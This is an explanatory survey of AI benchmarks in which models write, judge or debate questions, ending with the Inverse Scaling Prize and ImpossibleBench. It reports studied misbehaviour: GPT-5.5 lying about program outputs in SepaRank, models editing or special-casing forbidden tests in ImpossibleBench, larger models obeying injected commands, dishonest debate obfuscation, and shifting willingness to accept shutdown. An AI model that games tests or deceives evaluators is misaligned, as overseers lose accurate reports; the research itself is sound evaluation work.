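The verifier discarded 11 of the 570 problems. Eighteen models attempted each of the remaining 559, for a total of 10,062 attempts. The combined rating gives equal weight to solving and writing:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Solver rating | Author rating | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
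| GPT-5.2 | High | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 |
| Grok 4.20 | High | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author by a wide margin. Other models solved 62.9% of its problems on average, the lowest rate for any author. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver of the 19 models and the worst author. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver but the eighth-best author.

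Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead depends on the equal weighting. If solving counted for three-quarters of the combined rating, GPT-5.4 would come first. The margins of error on the two models' combined ratings also overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

Weak authors tended to write textbook exercises. Grok 4.20 wrote a problem whose numerical answer follows directly from standard formulas in algebra, and every model solved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a problem about how many groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetries) have 2,024 elements and meet one further condition. Only eight models found the answer, 15. A solver first has to work out what the condition implies about the group's structure, and no formula gives that.

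Technical language was a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of advanced terms, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved another of its problems, which asked how many ways the corners of a twelve-sided polygon can be coloured under a few simple rules. The topology problem was fairly direct to solve once a model recognised which theory it needed, but nothing in the colouring problem hinted at an approach.

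### Do the problems keep up?

Xu and colleagues argue that MathDuels resists saturation because each stronger model that joins writes harder problems. Their direct evidence is one comparison involving the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Of the problems those two wrote, 27.6% were failed by at least one of the three most accurate other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5), compared with 8.0% of the problems written by all the other models.

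MathDuels reports 275 problems by newcomers, which can't be right for this tournament, since two authors with 30 problems each could have written at most 60. The percentages would fit 16 of 58 newcomers' problems and 40 of 501 others, and 58 and 501 add up to the 559 valid problems. If those are the real counts, the gap between the percentages is still far too large to be due to chance.

This comparison makes the newcomers look better than it should, because the other 17 authors include small models and models at low effort. The 17 also include the former top three. Models don't attempt their own problems, so a problem written by one of those three could defeat only the other two. A fairer test is whether the newcomers write harder problems than GPT-5.2, the best of the earlier authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's author rating is 197 points higher than GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.2 by only 46 points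 as an author, although it leads by 221 as a solver.

The best solver rating rose by 221 points from the earlier models to the newcomers, and the best author rating rose by 197. Since the two rose by similar amounts, the test would stay about as hard as before for the strongest solver. However, this is only one comparison, and author ratings based on 30 problems are imprecise.

However, the newcomers wrote only about a tenth of the problems. Including them raises the average author rating from about 1191 to 1228, so they made the average problem less than 40 points harder. The test as a whole became easier for the strongest solver. The organisers could prevent this by retiring problems written by older models, but this would weaken the link between old and new ratings.

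Most of the problems are already easy for good solvers. Of all the problems, 39% were solved by every model, so they can't help rank the models. The models averaged 82.5% in discrete mathematics, the hardest field, and 92.2% in probability and statistics. The harder problems still separate the top two models from most of the others, but many of the middle rankings are uncertain.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the procedure that people designed. Xu and colleagues had the four strongest author models write problems in three ways and recorded 432 attempts at each set. When the models wrote a problem in one step, solvers failed 5.1% of the time. Having the model first write its own prompt raised this to 9.5%, and adding the rewriting stage raised it to 25.0%. If all the problems in a set were equally hard, the full procedure would have added about 320 points of difficulty over one-step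 writing, more than the newest author models added over the old ones.

Better procedures could therefore keep the test hard for a while even if models stopped getting better at writing problems. They also complicate comparisons over time, because the effect of a change in the prompts could be mistaken for progress in the models. Letting solvers run code lowered the failure rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty didn't come from lengthy calculation.

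### A referee that also competes

GPT-5.4 is the tournament's best solver, its second-best problem writer and its verifier. When answers differ, it may have to choose between its own answer and another model's. To see whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers chose the same answer on 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They disagreed on two, and the researchers found that each verifier was wrong on one. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 wasn't systematically favouring its own answers.

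The check is much less informative about which problems to discard. The two verifiers made the same decision on 97.5% of problems, so they disagreed on about ten, almost as many as the 11 that GPT-5.4 discarded in the whole tournament. A verifier that never discarded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often.

The verifier also checks a problem only when a solver's answer differs from the author's. If every solver makes the same mistake as the author, the wrong answer goes unchecked and they all get credit for it. This should be rare, but models trained on similar data could share some mistakes.

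A more serious limit appears when one model gets far ahead of the others and writes a problem that only it can solve. The verifier then has to recognise one correct answer among up to 18 wrong ones. This is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but at some level of difficulty the verifier will start discarding good problems or accepting wrong answers. The organisers can switch to stronger verifiers as new models come out, but usable problems can only get as hard as the best available model can check.

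### The Token Games: puzzles that a program can check

The Token Games, by Henniger and Poesia, doesn't need a model as referee. One model writes a short Python function that takes an input and returns true or false, and it must also supply an input that makes the function return true. If that input doesn't work, the opponent scores a point. If it does, the opponent has to find any input that works. The writer scores if the opponent fails, and nobody scores if the opponent succeeds.

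In one puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a string of letters that returns itself when a Python function runs it as code. The answer is the single letter x, because the function stores its input in a variable named x. The puzzle looks impossible because Python normally needs quotation marks around text, and GPT-4o failed to solve it.

The tournament had 18 models and 918 duels of 14 turns each, and it cost about $2,350. Three repetitions produced nearly the same ranking. Although no person wrote any of the puzzles, the ranking broadly agreed with those from established tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (a rank correlation of 0.69) and ARC-AGI-2 (0.84).

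Writing a winning puzzle was much harder than solving one. Opponents solved the puzzle in 55.6% of turns, the writer's own solution was wrong in another 28.2%, and the writer won the remaining 16%. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always supplied a correct solution, but its puzzles were so easy that it won only 1.8% of its turns as writer. Gemini 3 Flash got its own solution wrong more than half the time.

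Reasoning effort mattered more for writing puzzles than for solving them. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of valid puzzles at high effort and 89.3% at low effort. But the share of its own puzzles for which it gave a wrong solution rose from about 10% at high effort to 66% at low effort. A model can easily write a puzzle that is too hard for its opponent if it doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself.

The models writing puzzles could see the earlier turns of a duel, and their puzzles became harder as it went on. Across all the duels, opponents solved 594 puzzles in the first turn and 490 in the last. Three other models that had not seen the duels attempted the puzzles afterwards and also did worse on the later ones. So models can write harder puzzles when they learn how their opponents are doing, although the effect was modest.

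#### An older model that wins

Stronger models do not always write harder questions. GPT-5.5 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on four of the five outside benchmarks in the comparison. But GPT-5.4 finished 301 Elo points ahead in MathDuels, which gives it an expected score of 85% against GPT-5.5. Although the two solved problems almost equally well, GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its turns as writer and GPT-5.5 won only 38.2%.

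GPT-5.4 may have won partly by working longer, since it produced about 2.4 times as much text in the tournament. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro produced slightly more than GPT-5.4 and came fourth. A newer model that does better on most other tests can still write easier questions, so a contest like this won't automatically get harder with each release.

GPT-5.4's choice of puzzles may also have helped. Nearly half involved hashing, a way of scrambling data that is easy to carry out and, in its strong forms, practically impossible to reverse. A writer can scramble a secret input and ask the opponent to recover it from the result. The writer already knows the answer, but even a much more capable solver may only be able to guess.

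Henniger and Poesia tested this by giving each model its own valid puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own, and GPT-5.5 solved 96.0%. About 15% of GPT-5.4's puzzles were never solved by either GPT-5.4 or its opponent. All of these had a working solution, but they may have tested whether a model knew a secret more than how well it could reason. If we remove such puzzles from both models' wins, GPT-5.4 still wins about 46% of its turns as writer and GPT-5.5 about 36%, which leaves about half of GPT-5.4's lead.

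Locks could become a bigger problem if models learn to rely on them. If two models always set unbreakable puzzles, each would score every time it wrote a problem, and all their duels would be draws. The questions would be as hard as possible but would no longer show which model is better. For now, many of these puzzles can be broken. For example, GPT-5.5 disguised the data of the first Bitcoin block and asked for a number that would have taken up to four billion guesses to find, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the block and recalled the number.

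### Questions that suit their author

Fior's thirty problems all needed the same method, so Tartaglia could solve them all once he found it. Models can also be narrow in the problems they write. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 wrote all the puzzles on elliptic-curve cryptography, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles in lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing computation. So the topics in such a test depend on which models enter.

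In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) tried to force models to vary their questions. One model writes a short program, and the others predict its output. Running the program gives the correct answer, and the model that wrote it supplies nine wrong ones. Each time a model attempts the question, it chooses among the correct answer and three of the wrong ones. Software measures how similar each new question is to the same writer model's earlier ones and rejects near-copies. Six models played 50 rounds.

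The prompt encouraged models to write questions that they could answer and their rivals could not. Gould and colleagues report that the models wrote questions that favoured themselves. The researchers kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the six models then did best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude Haiku 3.5, had no questions that met the 55% threshold.

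The selection could explain much of that pattern. Dropping the questions a model answers correctly puts that model at a disadvantage, as with the filter models for Humanity's Last Exam, while keeping only those questions gives it an advantage. The result shows that a model that checks its own answers can find questions that suit it, but it is weak evidence that models know their own strengths when they write questions.

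Such a bias would distort the ranking more in SKATE than in MathDuels or The Token Games, because only SKATE counts models' answers to their own questions. Even without those answers, a company could benefit if its models found each other's questions easier. Nine of the 19 models in MathDuels came from OpenAI and Google, and these wrote nearly half of its problems. Henniger and Poesia looked for this effect in their own tournament. After adjusting for how good each writer and solver was, they found that models were only about half a percentage point more likely to solve a puzzle written by a model from their own company, a difference well within what chance could produce.

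SKATE also suggests that models can sometimes write questions that distinguish between stronger models. Questions by four weaker models clearly separated Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, and the ranking hardly changed when those two added their own questions. This probably works only while the question writers are not much weaker than the solvers. As the gap grows, more problems become too easy to separate the solvers, like the many MathDuels problems that every model solved.

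SKATE's questions are hard only for a model that can't run code. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that any other model can get the answer by running the program. They also note that all the models in a game might share a weakness that none of them writes questions about.

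## SepaRank: questions without an answer key

In MathDuels a strong model settles disputes about answers, and in The Token Games a Python program does. Both arrangements limit the questions, because a program can check only what can be written as code and a model can't reliably settle disputes about questions that are too hard for it. If models start to write questions whose answers no person, program or model can check, evaluators will need another way to score those answers.

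One shortcut is to trust the model that wrote the question, but that model can then cheat in two ways. It can ask about private information, such as "What number am I thinking of?" It can also ask a trapdoor question, which only its writer can realistically answer. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask its opponent to factor the result. Some of GPT-5.4's hashing puzzles in The Token Games were also trapdoor questions.

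About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles in the same tournament involved cryptography, where trapdoors are common. Henniger and Poesia gave puzzles from the duels to three other models, which solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those on manipulating digits.

### Rewarding disagreement

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos et al., 2026) proposes SepaRank, a game that needs no referee to judge whether answers are true. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each report the probability that the committed answer is yes.

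The proposer earns more when the solvers' reports are further apart:

reward = 4 × average of (report − mean report)²

The average is the variance of the reports, and multiplying it by 4 makes the highest possible reward 1. If five solvers report 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and four reports are 0.5 away from it. The variance is 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2, so the reward is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If all five report 0.5, the variance and the reward are both zero.

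Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the committed answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Under this rule, called the Brier score, a solver minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real confidence. A solver with 80% confidence in a yes has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, and 0.20 if it reports 1. A solver that always reports 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 on every question.

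Under these rules, neither kind of cheating earns points if the solvers report their uncertainty accurately. A proposer might ask whether it is thinking of an odd number, or whether the middle digit of a huge number's smaller prime factor is odd. The solvers would all report 0.5, and the proposer would score nothing. In a duel, either question would probably have won a point eventually.

Real solvers are sometimes overconfident. GPT-4o-mini favored the wrong answer on 40% of questions while remaining confident, and its average penalty was 0.388, higher than if it had always reported 0.5. If four solvers report 0.5 on an unguessable question and an overconfident fifth reports 1, the proposer earns 0.16.

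The formula also favours trick questions. Suppose the answer to a question is yes, and three of five solvers correctly report 1. If the other two are unsure and report 0.5, the variance is 0.06. If the question misleads them into reporting 0, the variance is 0.24, four times as much. Proposers therefore gain more from questions that mislead weaker models than from questions that leave them uncertain. As models become better calibrated, their reports should move closer together, even if the gaps in ability stay the same.

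A proposer can also widen a small gap between solvers by combining several questions into one. If one solver is 99% sure of each of ten true statements and another is 90% sure, they barely disagree on any one. But if they treat the statements as independent and are asked whether all ten are true, the first should report about 90% and the second about 35%. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, and no model tried it in their experiments.

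### The first trial

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five providers in two versions of the game. In one, proposers wrote questions in ordinary language. In the other, they wrote short Python programs that output 0 or 1, and solvers had to predict the committed answer without running the code. Each version had ten games of 20 rounds, and in each round every model proposed one question to a panel of five solvers. This produced 2,200 questions and 11,000 reports per version.

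Each round, a model is rated as a proposer and as a solver by how many standard deviations it is above or below the field's average. Its score for the round is the average of the two ratings, and its final score is the sum over all 20 rounds. arxiviq's *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, gives the top three scores for the program version: 12.9 for GPT-5.5, 9.7 for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 for Qwen 3.7 Max. GPT-4o-mini came last with −6.9. GPT-5.5 was therefore about 0.65 standard deviations above the field per round, on average. In the ordinary-language version, its lead over GPT-5.4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

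The rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on established benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 for Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. With 11 models, a measured correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value from about 0.8 to 0.98. The wide range of models raises the correlation, because almost any test of ability would put GPT-5.5 near the top and GPT-4o-mini near the bottom.

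To save money, Han and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, and many neighbouring models were too close to rank reliably. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, but improved in a later test with reasoning turned on. The trial is promising evidence that the game can separate strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence of how the best models would rank with more reasoning.

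It is also harder to reward questions that separate the best models from each other. A proposer can get a high reward for a question that strong models can answer and weak ones can't, even though it doesn't show which strong model is better. SepaRank therefore gradually puts higher-scoring models on the panels more often. According to arxiviq, it updates their chances of selection every five rounds.

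### When lying pays

Han and colleagues could run the programs, so they knew when a proposer had committed to the wrong output. Proposers committed to the right output 87% of the time, but the questions with false commitments scored 2.4 times as high. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, also made false commitments most often, on 41% of its programs.

GPT-5.5 would use the same kind of program several times, sometimes with a true commitment and sometimes with a false one. One example used Python's NaN ("not a number"), which doesn't equal itself, although a list containing it can equal itself. A solver had to work out what the program would output and then guess whether GPT-5.5 had told the truth about it.

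The figure of 2.4 doesn't prove that a lie raises the reward for its own question, because that reward depends only on reports the solvers make before they see the commitment. Han and colleagues suggest that a proposer known for lying splits the panel between solvers that take the program at face value and those that expect a trick. Some false commitments may also be honest mistakes about confusing programs, which would split the solvers anyway.

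Lying also improves the proposer's own position as a solver. Each model is scored against the field, and a false commitment penalises the rivals that read the program correctly, while the proposer never has to answer its own question.

Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, committed to the true output 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs had comments, most of which explained the computation. The solvers usually agreed on the answer, so its average reward as a proposer was only 0.086. It was the third-best solver in the program version but came fifth overall, partly because it wrote code that was easy to understand.

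A question in ordinary language doesn't need to have one correct answer. One proposer asked whether the reader's player name was on a list of five, so the answer depended on who was reading. This proposer had previously answered such questions as if they were about itself, and GPT-5.5 used that pattern to predict the commitment. Another proposer asked in some rounds whether the year was 2025 and in another whether it was 2026, and committed to yes each time, so Kimi K2.7 predicted yes.

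These solvers were predicting the proposer's behaviour, which needn't match the facts. Proposers also copied questions that had worked for others, so a model could earn a good reward with a question it could not have thought of itself. Duplicates rose from 3% of ordinary-language questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

SepaRank therefore measures a mixture of knowledge, calibration, and skill at predicting and misleading other models. Han and colleagues expected models with more general intelligence to be better at predicting others, and the correlations with benchmarks fit that view. But those correlations come from models that nobody had trained to win this game. Such training might make a model better at deceiving others without improving its mathematics. For questions about programs, the organisers could remove much of the incentive to mislead by scoring solvers against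 the real output. That would bring back the answer key, though, and it wouldn't work for open-ended questions, which have no real output.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, try to reward honesty without an answer key. They use peer prediction, a method that economists developed for collecting truthful reports from crowds. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be weak, estimates how likely one model is to give a particular answer. The expert then sees a second model's answer and makes a new estimate:

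score of the second answer = log(new estimate) − log(old estimate)

The second answer scores about 0.69 if it raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, and about −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 10%. An informative answer should help predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues found that this method resisted deception better as the gap between the answering models and the expert grew. It still worked when the answering models were over 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

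The proof shows that answering honestly is a stable strategy under certain assumptions about the models' beliefs, but a model can be honest and mistaken. If all the models hold the same false belief, a wrong answer will predict the others' answers very well. The method is therefore better at discouraging lies than at finding errors the models share.

### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

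A mathematician who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to check a claim that line 12 divides by zero. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base an evaluation on this difference. They count an answer as correct unless a rival model claims it contains a specific error and that claim is upheld. People check only the disputed claims.

The procedure has several steps:

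1. A model writes a question and answers it. Every other model can attack the question as badly posed or the answer as wrong, and one successful attack removes the question.
2. The other models answer the question. The author accepts each answer or criticises it.
3. If there is a criticism, the two models debate it for up to five turns each.
4. The remaining models vote on the criticism. If they disagree, a person decides.

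A critic can also win by showing that an answer leaves out a crucial step. Otherwise, a model could protect a weak proof by making it too vague to refute.

The ratings use another version of the formula for exams and matches:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(answerer's strength − author's strength − question adjustment)))

P is the chance that the answer survives. The adjustment accounts for some of an author's questions being harder than others. If the answerer is two units stronger than the author and the adjustment is zero, P is 88%. If the question is one unit harder than the author's average, P falls to 73%. The author's strength covers both writing hard questions and finding mistakes in the answers.

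Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. After the first step, 1,897 attempts remained for the ratings, and the answerer won 1,226 of them. The ratings predicted the winner of unseen attempts 92% of the time, while always predicting the more common result was right 65% of the time. The models' ratings as answerers broadly matched their results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

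The four strongest models clustered at the top. The example questions resemble university exercises, such as finding the singular points of a curve, and GPT-5.4 judged up to 99% of a model's answers correct. The trial shows that the method works on mathematics people can already check, but doesn't test it on questions beyond human ability.

People took about 90 hours to judge 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, or roughly half an hour per claim. At that rate, checking all 1,819 answers in the main experiment would have taken about 880 hours. This is probably an underestimate, because a full answer usually takes longer to check than a single claim.

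Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with weak models, and the rankings hardly changed. But people had decided criticisms in only 44 of the 1,897 attempts, about 2%, so even a very bad judge could hardly have changed the ranking. The result therefore gives little support to their conclusion, on the project's website, that if GPT-3.5 can correctly benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

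A weak judge can fail even on a small claim. In one case, a critic pointed out that an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the answerer admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5, the judge, explained that the critic was right but voted for the answerer.

### What the method owes to debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped the judge could recognise a mistake once an opponent had pointed it out, even if the judge couldn't solve the whole problem. Researchers have mostly studied debate as a way to supervise strong models, but Marro and colleagues use it to rate them.

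*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version that narrows a dispute about a long computation to one step. One model works through the computation and gives the probability of each next result. The other model accepts each probability or stops the debate by objecting. The judge then checks only the disputed probability, so it can settle disputes about computations too long for it to carry out.

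This works only if the second model objects at the right place. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how a dishonest debater can prevent that by breaking an easy question into many difficult claims. The opponent may know that one of the claims is false but not which one. Marro and colleagues' rule against missing steps wouldn't help if every step were present and the error were in a hard one.

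The 2025 paper proposes that the second model instead estimate the probability that each claim is true. The first model must then identify which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. An honest second model can defeat an incorrect argument this way without finding its flaw, but the method needs further assumptions to ensure that correct arguments succeed.

### Errors that no critic finds

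Marro and colleagues treat an answer as correct if nobody finds an error in it. They acknowledge that correctness in this sense depends on the critics, the judge and the budget. In the main stage, only the question's author critiques each answer, so a wrong answer counts as correct if that one critic misses the error.

Adding critics helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two critics each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, together they miss 8%.

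Real models do make overlapping mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), both overseers accepted 13.3% of the false claims when researchers used the models' written verdicts, and 9.1% when they used probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate, but their mistakes overlapped at least as much.

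Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low rate for frontier models is encouraging, but the check can't detect an error that both models make, because their answers would agree.

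Missed errors also distort the ratings. When an answer survives, either the question was easy or the critic overlooked a mistake, and the result is the same either way. Marro and colleagues therefore don't rate question-writing and criticism separately.

Stronger critics can re-examine old answers later, so the ratings can change without new questions. Until such critics exist, the method favours the strongest model, which can find its rivals' mistakes better than they can find its own. Its rating may therefore exaggerate its lead.

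## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tests that stronger models fail more often

Every design described so far relies on stronger models being more likely to get any given question right. A few tests have become harder in the most literal sense, with stronger models getting more questions wrong than weaker ones. This is called inverse scaling.

One cause is how language models learn. They start by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. If people often write something false, the best prediction is false too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that training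 models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them bigger.

### The contest and its winners

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more tasks on which stronger models do worse, and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Anyone could submit a task with at least 300 examples, results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and an argument for why the failure mattered. The organisers then tested submissions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trend wasn't specific to GPT-3. They offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000.

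The organizers also had people answer a sample of the questions in each winning task, and their answers matched the answer key at least 98% of the time. This check was essential because a wrong key can produce inverse scaling. For example, a model that answers every true-or-false question correctly would score zero if the key swapped true and false.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned. Nobody won a larger prize, mainly because no task showed convincingly enough that the failure would do harm in real use.

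McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four likely causes:

- Strong prior: text that the model memorised in training outweighs what the prompt says.
- Unwanted imitation: the model copies human mistakes, as in TruthfulQA.
- Distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- Misleading examples: the worked examples in the prompt are all correct but happen to suggest a wrong rule.

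Memo Trap is a strong-prior task. In one question, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The right answer is "heavy", but a model that knows the proverb well tends to continue with "fonder". Smaller models had memorised less, so they made this kind of mistake less often.

Hindsight Neglect uses misleading examples. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, so on average he would lose $46.70. He takes the bet and happens to win, but the right answer is still no. In all ten worked examples before the question, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could have learned that any winning bet was a good one. Small models learned neither rule and guessed, while larger ones learned the wrong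 rule and scored below chance.

### Why many of the trends reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a series of Google models. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest.

| Likely cause | Task | What the model has to do | Scores as PaLM got larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Fell, then rose |
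| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase with a different word | Fell, then rose |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a symbol with a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Fell |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Ignore a command hidden in the text | Fell |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Fell, then rose |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Fell |
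| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Fell, then rose |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then rose |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Fell |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Fell, then rose |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Rose |

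Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the recoveries, although they didn't test this. The formula for exams and matches shows how it could work. It can't produce a falling score by itself, but two copies of it can. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a tempting wrong rule with a difficulty of 1000 and a right rule with a difficulty of 1600. A model that has mastered the right rule gets the question right. A model that has mastered only the wrong rule gets it wrong, and a model that has mastered neither guesses:

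P = right + (1 − right) × (1 − wrong) / 2

Here "right" and "wrong" are the chances that the model has mastered each rule.

| Model's ability | Has mastered the wrong rule | Has mastered the right rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 800 | 24% | 1% | 39% |
| 1200 | 76% | 9% | 20% |
| 1600 | 97% | 50% | 51% |
| 2000 | 99.7% | 91% | 91% |

Both skills improve steadily, but the score falls to 20% before it recovers. Someone who tested only the first three models would conclude that the test gets harder as models improve.

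GPT-4 also reversed the decline on several of the real tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM's scores had still been falling. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Larger models can recover lost accuracy and still not solve the task. On several tasks, PaLM's largest model did no better than its smallest, and on NeQA even the best result was close to chance.

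McKenzie and colleagues thought susceptibility to prompt injection was especially likely to keep getting worse. In that task, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The smallest models couldn't repeat or capitalise the sentences reliably. Somewhat larger models could, but even larger ones began to obey the commands. Because they were better at following instructions, they also followed the ones they were supposed to ignore. As a remedy, the researchers suggested marking which parts of the text are instructions during training.

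A single worked example in the prompt turned all four of PaLM's remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, scores on four tasks rose with model size, and scores on Modus Tollens were almost perfect at every size. Leading models now reason by default before they answer, so they probably do much better on these tasks than the models of 2022. But a high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for years and may be in the training data.

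### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Inverse scaling can also occur as a model reasons for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and varied how long it reasoned. Longer reasoning did little harm to performance on the prize's tasks or on standard arithmetic tests, so they built new tasks on which it made performance worse.

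In one of these tests, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

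In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few real students' grades as examples largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked models to reason more or less. Second, they let models choose how long to reason, then compared the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question. The second method gives weaker evidence, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. The sharpest drop, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 on the fruit question with five distractions, appeared only with the second method. Opus 4's drop appeared with both, so longer reasoning probably caused part of it.

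The pattern also differed between models. With snippets of Python code as distractions, OpenAI's o3 did better when asked to reason longer, while Opus 4 did worse. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Training may be able to remove this problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned longer, and that after ordinary training on right answers, longer reasoning still gave no clear benefit. When training also rewarded good reasoning, longer reasoning helped until accuracy peaked at 77.1%, at 35 to 40 tokens. That is so short that the result is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

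### ImpossibleBench: when passing means cheating

Some tests measure conduct instead of skill, and a stronger model may do worse on them because breaking the rules also takes skill. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that no program that follows the task description can pass. For example, the tests might require a function that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

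ImpossibleBench uses altered versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Each task has a "one-off" version, with one wrong expected value, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests contradict each other. The models could see and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected output. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off tasks was 2.9%.

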